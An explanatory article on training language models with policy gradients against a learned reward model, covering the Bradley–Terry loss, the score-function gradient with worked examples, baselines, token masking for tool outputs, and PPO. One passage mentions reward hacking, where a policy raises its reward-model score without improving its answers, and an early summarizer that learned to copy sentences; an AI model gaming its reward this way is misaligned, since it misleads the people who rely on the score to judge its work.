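# Training language models with policy gradients against a learned reward model

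## Where the gradient stops between the reward model and the language model

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text plausibly, but not necessarily at answering well, so they usually train it further using some measure of quality. In one common method, the measure comes from a second network, the reward model, which has been trained on human or AI judgements to score any answer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

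Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from an error measured at the output and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. This gives the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. But the reward model receives the language model's output as discrete tokens sampled at random, and backpropagation can't compute a gradient through that sampling step. The usual solution is to use policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that need the reward model's score but not the score's gradient.

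The language model is called the policy, a probability distribution over completions (whole answers) for a given prompt. Three things can vary independently: how the training signal gets from the reward model's score to the policy, whether the reward model stays frozen or keeps learning while the policy trains, and what the reward model learned to measure. The break in the gradient concerns only the first.

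### From game clips to chat models

The method was first applied outside language, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the tasks' own rewards. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on its scores. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices taught the model a style well enough that people preferred it to the original 86% of the time. Summarization worked less well. After 60,000 labels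 the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained its labellers more closely and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

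By 2023 this recipe was a key part of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their chat models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Variants have since developed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It also covers feedback from AI models instead of people, and verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right.

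### How comparisons become a score

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people are poor at giving text consistent absolute scores, so, like Christiano's group, they asked people to choose between samples instead. The reward model learns from those choices to give each sample a numerical score.

The reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model. Engineers replace the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a small linear layer called the scalar head, which outputs a single number. The network takes in a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$, and the head computes a score $r(x,y)$, usually from the network's internal state at the last token.

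To fit that score, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring completion $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

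$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives completion A a score of 1.5 and completion B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 0.77. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.26, and the gradient pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with a strength of 0.23. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.46, and the gradient pushes A's score down and B's score up, each with a strength of 0.77. The strength always equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen.

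The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.3. This leaves the scale with no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The two completions in a pair also answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first answer is better.

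Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine completions per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled these pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together. In a separate test, they trained reward models on some groups of labellers and held one group out. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there wasn't much room for a better predictor of these labels. But a labeller's choice is only a proxy for quality, so the language model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking.

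### Which derivative is missing

Researchers often say that one can't differentiate the reward of a language model. That is loose, because the quantity that training tries to raise does have a gradient. For a single prompt it is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy generates completion $y$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which varies smoothly with $\theta$. The score $r(x,y)$ of any particular completion is just a fixed number. So $J$ is smooth too, and with a short enough list of possible completions one could compute its gradient exactly. The list is never short. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Ziegler and colleagues' style task called for continuations of 24 tokens, which makes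 roughly $10^{113}$ possible continuations.

The only practical option is to sample a few completions and score those, and the gradient stops at the sampling step. For example, a policy might produce a single token, "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. If the reward model gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of −1, the expected reward is 0.8. Moving one percentage point of probability from "No" to "Yes" raises it by 0.03, so its derivative with respect to the probability of "Yes" is 3.

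To sample an output, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "Yes" if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.35, the output is "Yes" and the score is 2. Raising the probability of "Yes" to 0.61 while keeping the same draw changes neither the output nor the score, so the derivative along this sample is zero. It is also zero for every other draw except one exactly at the boundary, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. Averaging these derivatives gives zero, but the correct answer is 3. The average score rises because the 1% of draws between 0.60 and 0.61 flip from "No" to "Yes" and gain 3 points each, and a derivative taken along a single sample misses those flips.

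Automatic differentiation software also can't pass a gradient through the sampling step. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero and accounts for the parameters' influence through the samples in a separate term. In a completion, the gradient stops at every position, since each sampled token goes back into the policy as input for the next. Training on next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because the tokens come from the dataset and the loss depends directly on the probabilities the model gives them.

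The networks on either side of the break are differentiable. A reward model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) relies on the score having a gradient with respect to those embeddings. That gradient describes how the score would change if an embedding moved slightly. But the moved embedding generally doesn't match any token, and the policy can only output tokens. Relaxations restore a path for the gradient by feeding the reward model a blend of token embeddings instead of the embedding of a single token.

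*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the main strategies for estimating the gradient of an average with respect to the distribution it is taken over, a general problem in statistics. Policy gradients use the score-function gradient, which multiplies each sample's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. This estimate works for discrete variables and is correct on average, but *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that its variance can be high.

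### Sampling, environments and scorers without gradients

The gradient path can break in three places, but in plain question answering with a scalar reward model, it breaks only at token sampling. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this case as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action appends its token to the state. The reward is zero until the policy outputs the end-of-sequence token, when it receives the score for the whole completion. The policy's sampling is the only part of this process that is random or unknown. The break also occurs in models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models predict all positions in parallel, and *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) reports that their sampling step still blocks the gradient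 from the reward model to the generator.

The gradient also stops when the policy acts on something outside itself, such as when a coding agent runs a program and reads the error message, or an assistant asks a question and a user replies. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) uses the standard formulation, in which the environment's next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action. Nobody has the derivative of a user's reply with respect to the wording of the question. Blending tokens doesn't help either, since a Python interpreter can't run a program containing an operator that is 60% plus and 40% minus. Christiano and colleagues were already working with such environments in 2017, but they said they chose policy gradients because their reward model kept changing during training and policy gradients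 had worked well with changing rewards before.

The scorer itself may also be non-differentiable. BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of translation and summary quality, count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. *DTO* (2026), a paper on rewriting stories, contrasts such measures, which are non-differentiable, with BARTScore, a neural scorer that is differentiable but cut off from the generator by its discrete input. Tests for code are non-differentiable too. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a generated program a reward of 1 if it passes the task's unit tests and 0 if it doesn't, with no slope between the two values.

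These differences matter a great deal for methods that use the scorer's gradient but very little for policy gradients, which need the final score and the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated. Text from a tool or a user becomes part of the context. The same training code can therefore use scores from a reward model, a test suite or a person. The two approaches can also be combined. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives an estimator with a score-function part for the random steps and an ordinary chain-rule part for the differentiable ones.

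Standard training against a scalar reward model therefore leaves information unused. The reward model could supply a gradient showing which parts of the completion its score is most sensitive to, but the policy-gradient update uses only the score. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) divides methods for diffusion models into those that backpropagate through the reward model and those that only query it for a score.

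### Scorers that grade steps and scorers that write

Scalar heads are no longer the only learned scorers. *Reward Modeling for Large Language Models*, a March 2026 tutorial by Zhang, Fang and Pechenizkiy, has separate sessions on preference-trained reward models, verifiable rewards, models that score outcomes or reasoning steps, and language models acting as judges. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes the Bradley–Terry model as the most common type of reward model.

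For mathematics and other multi-step reasoning, developers can train an outcome reward model on solutions whose final answers are known to be right or wrong. At every token, it estimates the probability that the solution will turn out correct. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, and learns from labels on individual steps. If the second step of a solution contains an error, a scalar head can only lower the score of the whole solution, while a process reward model can lower the score of that step. This gives the policy more detailed feedback, but the steps are still made of sampled tokens, so the gradient of the scores can't pass back through them and the policy still has to be trained with policy gradients.

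A judge is a language model that writes an explanation before it scores. With one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge compares two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must give a short explanation first and then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Other judges score a single answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers can use such verdicts to train an ordinary scalar reward model, in which case the policy trains against a differentiable scorer as before. If the judge scores the policy's completions directly, the gradient also stops inside the scorer, because the verdict depends on the explanation, which is a string of sampled tokens.

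Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always outputs its most probable token, makes its scores steadier but doesn't restore the gradient, because the most probable token stays the same under a small change in the input and then switches abruptly. If the judge gives a verdict without an explanation, one could use the probability it assigns to each verdict, which is a smooth function of the embeddings of the answers. If it writes an explanation first, the gradient would have to pass through two strings of sampled text, the completion and the explanation. Lu and colleagues had the same problem in a system where several language models pass written messages to one another, and they trained every model with a policy gradient on the final reward instead of backpropagating through the messages. Policy gradients also work with a judge that writes an explanation, but with some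 extra noise, because a judge that samples its explanation may score the same completion differently on a second reading.

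## The score-function gradient, derived and worked by hand

The derivation starts from the definition of the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Differentiating it term by term gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The score $r(x,y)$ doesn't contain $\theta$, so the derivative acts only on the probabilities. This formula is exact but has far too many terms to add up. We can't estimate it by sampling yet, because sampling estimates averages weighted by each completion's probability, and this sum doesn't have those weights.

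A short piece of algebra supplies them. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own completions. We can estimate it by sampling a completion, scoring it with the reward model, and multiplying that score by the gradient of the completion's log-probability. Statisticians call this gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the score function, but the name is unrelated to the reward model's score.

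On average, the score-function estimator gives the correct gradient for the one-token policy that answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 (score 2) and "No" with probability 0.4 (score −1), where differentiating along samples gave 0 instead of 3. It multiplies each sample's score by the derivative of its log-probability. With respect to the probability of "Yes", that derivative is 1/0.6 for "Yes" and −1/0.4 for "No". A sampled "Yes" therefore gives an estimate of 2 × (1/0.6) ≈ 3.33, and a sampled "No" gives (−1) × (−1/0.4) = 2.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to exactly 3.

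The rule comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who studied small networks whose units produce random outputs. He changed each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log g}{\partial w}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability of the output that the unit actually produced, and $b$ is a reference level called the baseline. He named the family REINFORCE, an acronym built from the parts of this formula. He also proved that, if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

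Moving the derivative inside the sum is safe for language models but not for every distribution. In a counterexample from Mohamed and colleagues, $x$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$ and the reward is $x$ itself. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so its true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2 because it leaves out the new outputs that become possible as $\theta$ rises. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability whatever the parameters are, so the set of possible completions never changes.

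### From one completion to a line of code

A completion's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For $N$ sampled completions, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y^i) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^i_t \mid x, y^i_{<t})$$

where $y^i_t$ is token $t$ of completion $i$ and $y^i_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, treats the whole completion as a single action that earns a single reward, and shows that working token by token leads to the same gradient. Every token gets the same multiplier, including those that had nothing to do with the score. Williams found in simulations that REINFORCE was slow in general and especially slow when one reward arrived at the end of several steps, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all of them.

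Policy-gradient training still uses backpropagation inside the policy. The software adds up the token log-probabilities, multiplies the sum by the reward, treating the reward as a constant, and backpropagates from the product through the policy's layers. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* calls such a product a surrogate loss, and Lambert writes it in three lines of code. The surrogate loss exists only so that automatic differentiation returns the right gradient, and its value doesn't measure how well training is going.

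*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the same gradient as in ordinary next-token training, except that the model generates the text and each response's gradient is multiplied by its reward. A negative reward makes the sampled text less likely, which training on good examples alone can't do directly.

### Three completions

Suppose a policy can give only three completions to some prompt. Completion A has probability 0.6 and reward 0.2, B has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, and C has probability 0.1 and reward 1.0. The expected reward is 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.37.

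The policy's adjustable parameters are three logits, $z_A$, $z_B$ and $z_C$. These are unrestricted numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising a completion's logit by a small amount raises its own log-probability by $1 - p$ times that amount, where $p$ is its probability. It lowers the log-probability of each of the others by $p$ times that amount. Putting these derivatives into the exact sum gives

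$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(r_j - J)$$

The gradient of expected reward with respect to each logit is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.37) = −0.102 for A, 0.3 × 0.13 = +0.039 for B, and 0.1 × 0.63 = +0.063 for C. Training should therefore lower A's logit and raise the other two.

A real policy has to learn from samples instead. Suppose it draws one completion, A, which is the most likely. The gradient of A's log-probability is +0.4 for A's logit, −0.3 for B's and −0.1 for C's. Multiplying by A's reward of 0.2 gives +0.08, −0.06 and −0.02. All three signs are wrong because A has the lowest reward of the three, but that reward is positive, so the update makes A more likely. With a learning rate of 1, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and the expected reward falls from 0.370 to 0.358.

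Subtracting a baseline of 0.37 from the reward fixes this. The difference, called the advantage, becomes the multiplier. It is 0.2 − 0.37 = −0.17, so the update is −0.068, +0.051 and +0.017. A's probability falls to 0.57 and the expected reward rises to 0.380. The table gives the updates for every possible sample.

| Completion sampled | How often | Change to the logits of A, B, C without a baseline | Change to the logits of A, B, C with baseline 0.37 |
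|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.080, −0.060, −0.020 | −0.068, +0.051, +0.017 |
| B | 30% | −0.300, +0.350, −0.050 | −0.078, +0.091, −0.013 |
| C | 10% | −0.600, −0.300, +0.900 | −0.378, −0.189, +0.567 |
| Average | | −0.102, +0.039, +0.063 | −0.102, +0.039, +0.063 |

Both columns average to the exact gradient. Without a baseline, A's logit falls on average only because the samples of B and C lower it by more than the more frequent samples of A raise it, and this takes many samples to show. Williams described the same effect in a unit with two outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, the unit makes whichever output it has just produced more likely, so the output probabilities follow a random walk that leans towards the better output but can still settle on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every step makes the better output more likely.

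### Why a baseline adds no bias

The proof takes one line. For a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on which completion the policy sampled, the average of the subtracted term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by the same total. In the example, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is +0.4 when the policy samples A, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.6 when it samples B or C, which happens 40% of the time. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.

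The baseline can and usually should depend on the prompt, since some prompts get high scores whatever the answer. It can't depend on the sampled completion, because a baseline equal to the completion's own reward, for example, would make every update zero. A common choice is the average reward of several completions sampled for the same prompt. Lambert notes that leaving the completion's own reward out of the average keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. If the average includes it, the expected gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ completions, so with four completions it shrinks by a quarter.

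A baseline changes the variance, here the average squared distance between the one-sample estimate and the exact gradient, summed over the three logits. The variance is 0.181 without a baseline and 0.043 with a baseline of 0.37. Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so in this example the baseline reduces the variance about as much as using four times as many samples would.

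A baseline can help much more with a learned reward model, because the model's reward scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change the exact policy gradient, but without a baseline it raises the variance from 0.18 to about 60. Sampling A would then raise A's logit by 4.08 instead of 0.08. A baseline that follows the average reward removes this problem because it also shifts by 10.

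*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the expected reward the baseline with the lowest variance. That isn't quite right, as Williams already noted in 1992. The best constant baseline is an average reward in which each completion also counts in proportion to the squared length of its log-probability gradient:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\,\big]}$$

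For the three completions this gives 0.53, and the variance falls further, to 0.029. However, B's reward of 0.5 is slightly below this baseline, so sampling B lowers its logit, although the exact gradient raises it. A single update can therefore move a logit in the wrong direction even when the baseline minimizes variance. This baseline is also harder to estimate than the mean reward, and Williams reports that Dayan found only a slight gain in speed from using it in simulations.

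### Tool results and user turns

So far the policy has written all the text after the prompt. An agent's rollout also contains text from elsewhere, such as search results, error messages or a user's replies. Write $a_t$ for what the policy writes on turn $t$, $s_t$ for the reply it gets, and $h_t$ for everything that came before $a_t$. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ with $T$ turns is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(s_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

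where $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing the prompt and $P$ describes how the environment responds. The log-derivative step works as before, with the whole rollout in place of the completion. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log p(x)}_{0} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log P(s_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{0}$$

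The prompt and environment terms vanish because neither contains $\theta$. Changing the policy's parameters can change which query it sends to a search engine, but not what the search engine returns for a given query.

Suppose a policy sends a certain query with probability 0.5, the search engine returns a certain page with probability 0.2, and the policy then writes a certain answer with probability 0.4. The probability of this rollout is 0.04. If an update raises the probability of the query to 0.51, the rollout's probability rises by 2%, to 0.0408. It would also rise by 2% if the search engine returned that page with probability 0.9. The gradient of a log-probability measures relative changes, so the environment's probability cancels.

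The environment still affects training because it determines how often each kind of rollout occurs, and its replies become context for the policy's later tokens. But we only have to run it and observe the result. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* stresses that the environment's probabilities need not be differentiable, or even known.

The environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$, an assumption that *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. The probability of text that arrives like a tool result can still depend on $\theta$. In *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a single language model acts as both a planner, which hands out subtasks, and a worker, which searches the web and reports back. The planner receives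 each report like any other tool result, but the worker runs on the same parameters, so its tokens keep their gradient terms and only the terms for the search results drop out. If the worker were a separate frozen model, everything it wrote would count as part of the environment.

The training code multiplies each token's log-probability by a mask, 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for all others. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes this as the straightforward extension from single-turn training and masks users' follow-up messages as well as tool outputs. The masked tokens stay in the context, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes that the policy needs them to decide what to do next.

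Leaving out the mask is a serious error, and more samples don't fix it. The gradient of a log-probability averages to zero only over tokens drawn from the policy's own distribution, and a search engine's output comes from a different one. The extra terms therefore don't average to zero, and they push the policy to predict the tool's output in rollouts that scored well. *ReToolSQL*, which trains a model to query databases, warns that the policy would learn to reproduce the rows the database returned. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the gradient when the environment produces unexpected text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask segment by segment during the rollout, then checking in code that it is as long as the token sequence and isn't all zeros.

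The derivation makes the same assumption about the reward. *REAL* (2026) breaks it on purpose, in training a language model to act as a judge. The model writes its reasoning and then predicts a grade, which the method computes as an average over the possible grades, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The reward depends on this predicted grade and therefore on $\theta$. That adds a second term to the gradient:

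$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta\,\big]$$

The first term trains the sampled reasoning, and the second trains the predicted grade by ordinary backpropagation.

Standard training against a reward model also makes the reward depend on $\theta$, but this dependence adds nothing to the expected gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which includes a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. In practice the software subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled completion, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term of the gradient is then $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero by the same argument as for a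 baseline. The software can therefore treat the penalised score as a constant when it computes the gradient.

### A case where both gradients exist

The pathwise gradient multiplies the derivative of the reward with respect to the output by the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. It cannot be used with tokens because they are discrete, but with a continuous output we can compare it with the score-function gradient. Let the output $x$ come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1$ and variance 1, and let the reward be $x^2$. The expected reward is $\mu^2 + 1 = 2$, and its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $2\mu = 2$.

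The pathwise gradient comes from writing $x = \mu + z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. With $z$ fixed, $x$ changes by the same amount as $\mu$, so the estimate is the slope of the reward $x^2$, which is $2x$. Williams used this rewriting in 1992 to backpropagate through units with normally distributed outputs, and noted that it fails for units that output only 0 or 1. The score-function estimate instead multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-density with respect to $\mu$, which is $x - \mu$, giving $x^2(x-1)$ when $\mu = 1$.

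If the draw is $x = 3$, the score-function estimate is 9 × 2 = 18 and the pathwise estimate is 6. If the draw is $x = 1$, the score-function estimate is 0 and the pathwise estimate is 2, which is the true gradient. Both estimates average 2 over many draws, but the score-function estimate varies much more.

| Estimator | Estimate from one draw | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | $x^2(x-1)$ | 2 | 30 |
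| Score function, baseline 2 | $(x^2-2)(x-1)$ | 2 | 18 |
| Pathwise | $2x$ | 2 | 4 |

We can check these values by writing everything in terms of $z$, whose second, fourth and sixth powers average 1, 3 and 15, and whose odd powers average 0. Without a baseline, the score-function estimate is $z + 2z^2 + z^3$. Its square averages 34, and subtracting the squared mean, 4, leaves a variance of 30. With a baseline of 2, the square averages 22 and the variance is 18. The pathwise estimate is $2 + 2z$, with variance 4. The score-function estimate therefore needs 7.5 times as many draws as the pathwise estimate for the same precision, or 4.5 times as many with the baseline of 2. The best constant baseline is 4, twice the mean reward, which still leaves a variance of 14.

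The pathwise gradient does well here because the slope of $x^2$ predicts nearby values well. It predicts them poorly for a rough reward such as $\cos 5x$, whose slope swings between −5 and 5 within a short distance, and the pathwise variance is about 12.5. The score-function gradient uses only the reward's value, which stays between −1 and 1, and its variance is about 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues plotted the variances for quadratic, exponential and cosine functions and found no ranking that holds for all of them. They add that the better estimator can change during training when the reward function is learned.

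The variance of the score-function estimator often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables, according to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. Each token is a sampled variable, and a completion can contain thousands of tokens. This is one reason researchers have tried relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax, which introduce some bias but give a usable gradient.

### Only the scores of sampled completions matter

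The reward model affects the estimate $\hat g$ only through the rewards $r(x,y^i)$. If two reward models give the same rewards to the sampled completions, they produce the same update, even if their gradients differ. This also holds with a baseline if the baseline is computed from those rewards.

The one-token policy shows how different two such reward models can be. Suppose the embedding of a token is a single number $e$, with "No" at 0 and "Yes" at 1. One reward model computes $3e - 1$ and the other computes $-1 + 13e - 10e^2$. Both give "No" a score of −1 and "Yes" a score of 2, so the policy gradient is the same for both. But at "Yes" the first has a slope of 3 and the second a slope of −7. A method that followed these slopes would move away from "No" with the first reward model and back towards it with the second.

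*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about discrete outputs in general. The true gradient of the expected reward depends on the reward only through its values at the possible outputs. Many smooth functions pass through those values, and they can have quite different slopes there. The slope of a reward model at a token's embedding is a prediction about nearby points, most of which match no token, so the policy gradient isn't missing anything by leaving it out. The slope may still be useful if the reward model is smooth enough that its slope at one token indicates how it would score another. With the normal distribution, the slope was reliable because the policy could output the nearby values of $x$.

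The policy is therefore unaffected by some faults in its reward model, such as steep or erratic gradients between tokens, or a wildly wrong score for a completion that the policy never samples. Suppose a faulty reward model gives completion C a score of 100 instead of 1. The exact gradient for C's logit rises from 0.063 to about 9. But the error changes the update only when the batch contains C, and a batch of eight samples has a 43% chance of containing none.

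## PPO, RLOO and GRPO: how the estimate becomes an update

Policy-gradient training repeats a cycle that starts with drawing a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or more completions for each prompt, and the software stores the log-probability of every sampled token. The reward model scores the finished completions, the software turns the scores into advantages, and backpropagation through the policy gives the gradient for an update. The updated policy then generates the next batch of completions. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, three widely used methods, differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and in how much they let one batch change the policy.

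*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used about 144,000 maths questions, generated 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens for each question in a batch, and updated the policy once before generating more. Completions that hit the length limit need separate treatment because a reward model scores unfinished answers unpredictably. Lambert describes scoring only the completions that reach an end-of-sequence token and penalising the rest.

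According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a value network, which predicts the reward. At two bytes per parameter, four 7-billion-parameter models take up 56 gigabytes in total. The policy and the value network need further memory for their gradients and optimiser state, since both are being trained. RLOO and GRPO have no value network. Many runs that train reasoning models also omit the KL penalty, so they don't need the reference policy either.

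Generation usually takes the most time because the policy produces tokens one after another, while the reward model and the update can process all the tokens of a completion in parallel. Reasoning models may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and Lambert notes that one slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Many systems therefore generate on one set of processors and train on another at the same time.

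### PPO: a ratio, a clip and a value network

Since generation is expensive, it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the score-function estimate is only correct for completions sampled from the current policy, and the policy changes after the first step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017, corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

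Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. If it gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the updated policy gives it 0.11, the ratio is 1.1. Multiplying by this ratio makes up for the fact that the updated policy would choose the token 10% more often. The correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is far from 1, so PPO limits it. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

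where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If the token has a positive advantage, its gradient disappears once its probability passes 0.12. If it has a negative advantage, its gradient disappears once its probability falls below 0.08.

Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the token's advantage is positive but updates to other tokens have lowered its probability to 0.07, taking the minimum keeps the gradient that pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes only the token's own gradient, so the gradients of other tokens can still move its ratio further outside the range.

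On the first gradient step, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO gives the ordinary score-function gradient. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common, so clipping often has little effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time in their runs, and that turning it off did no harm.

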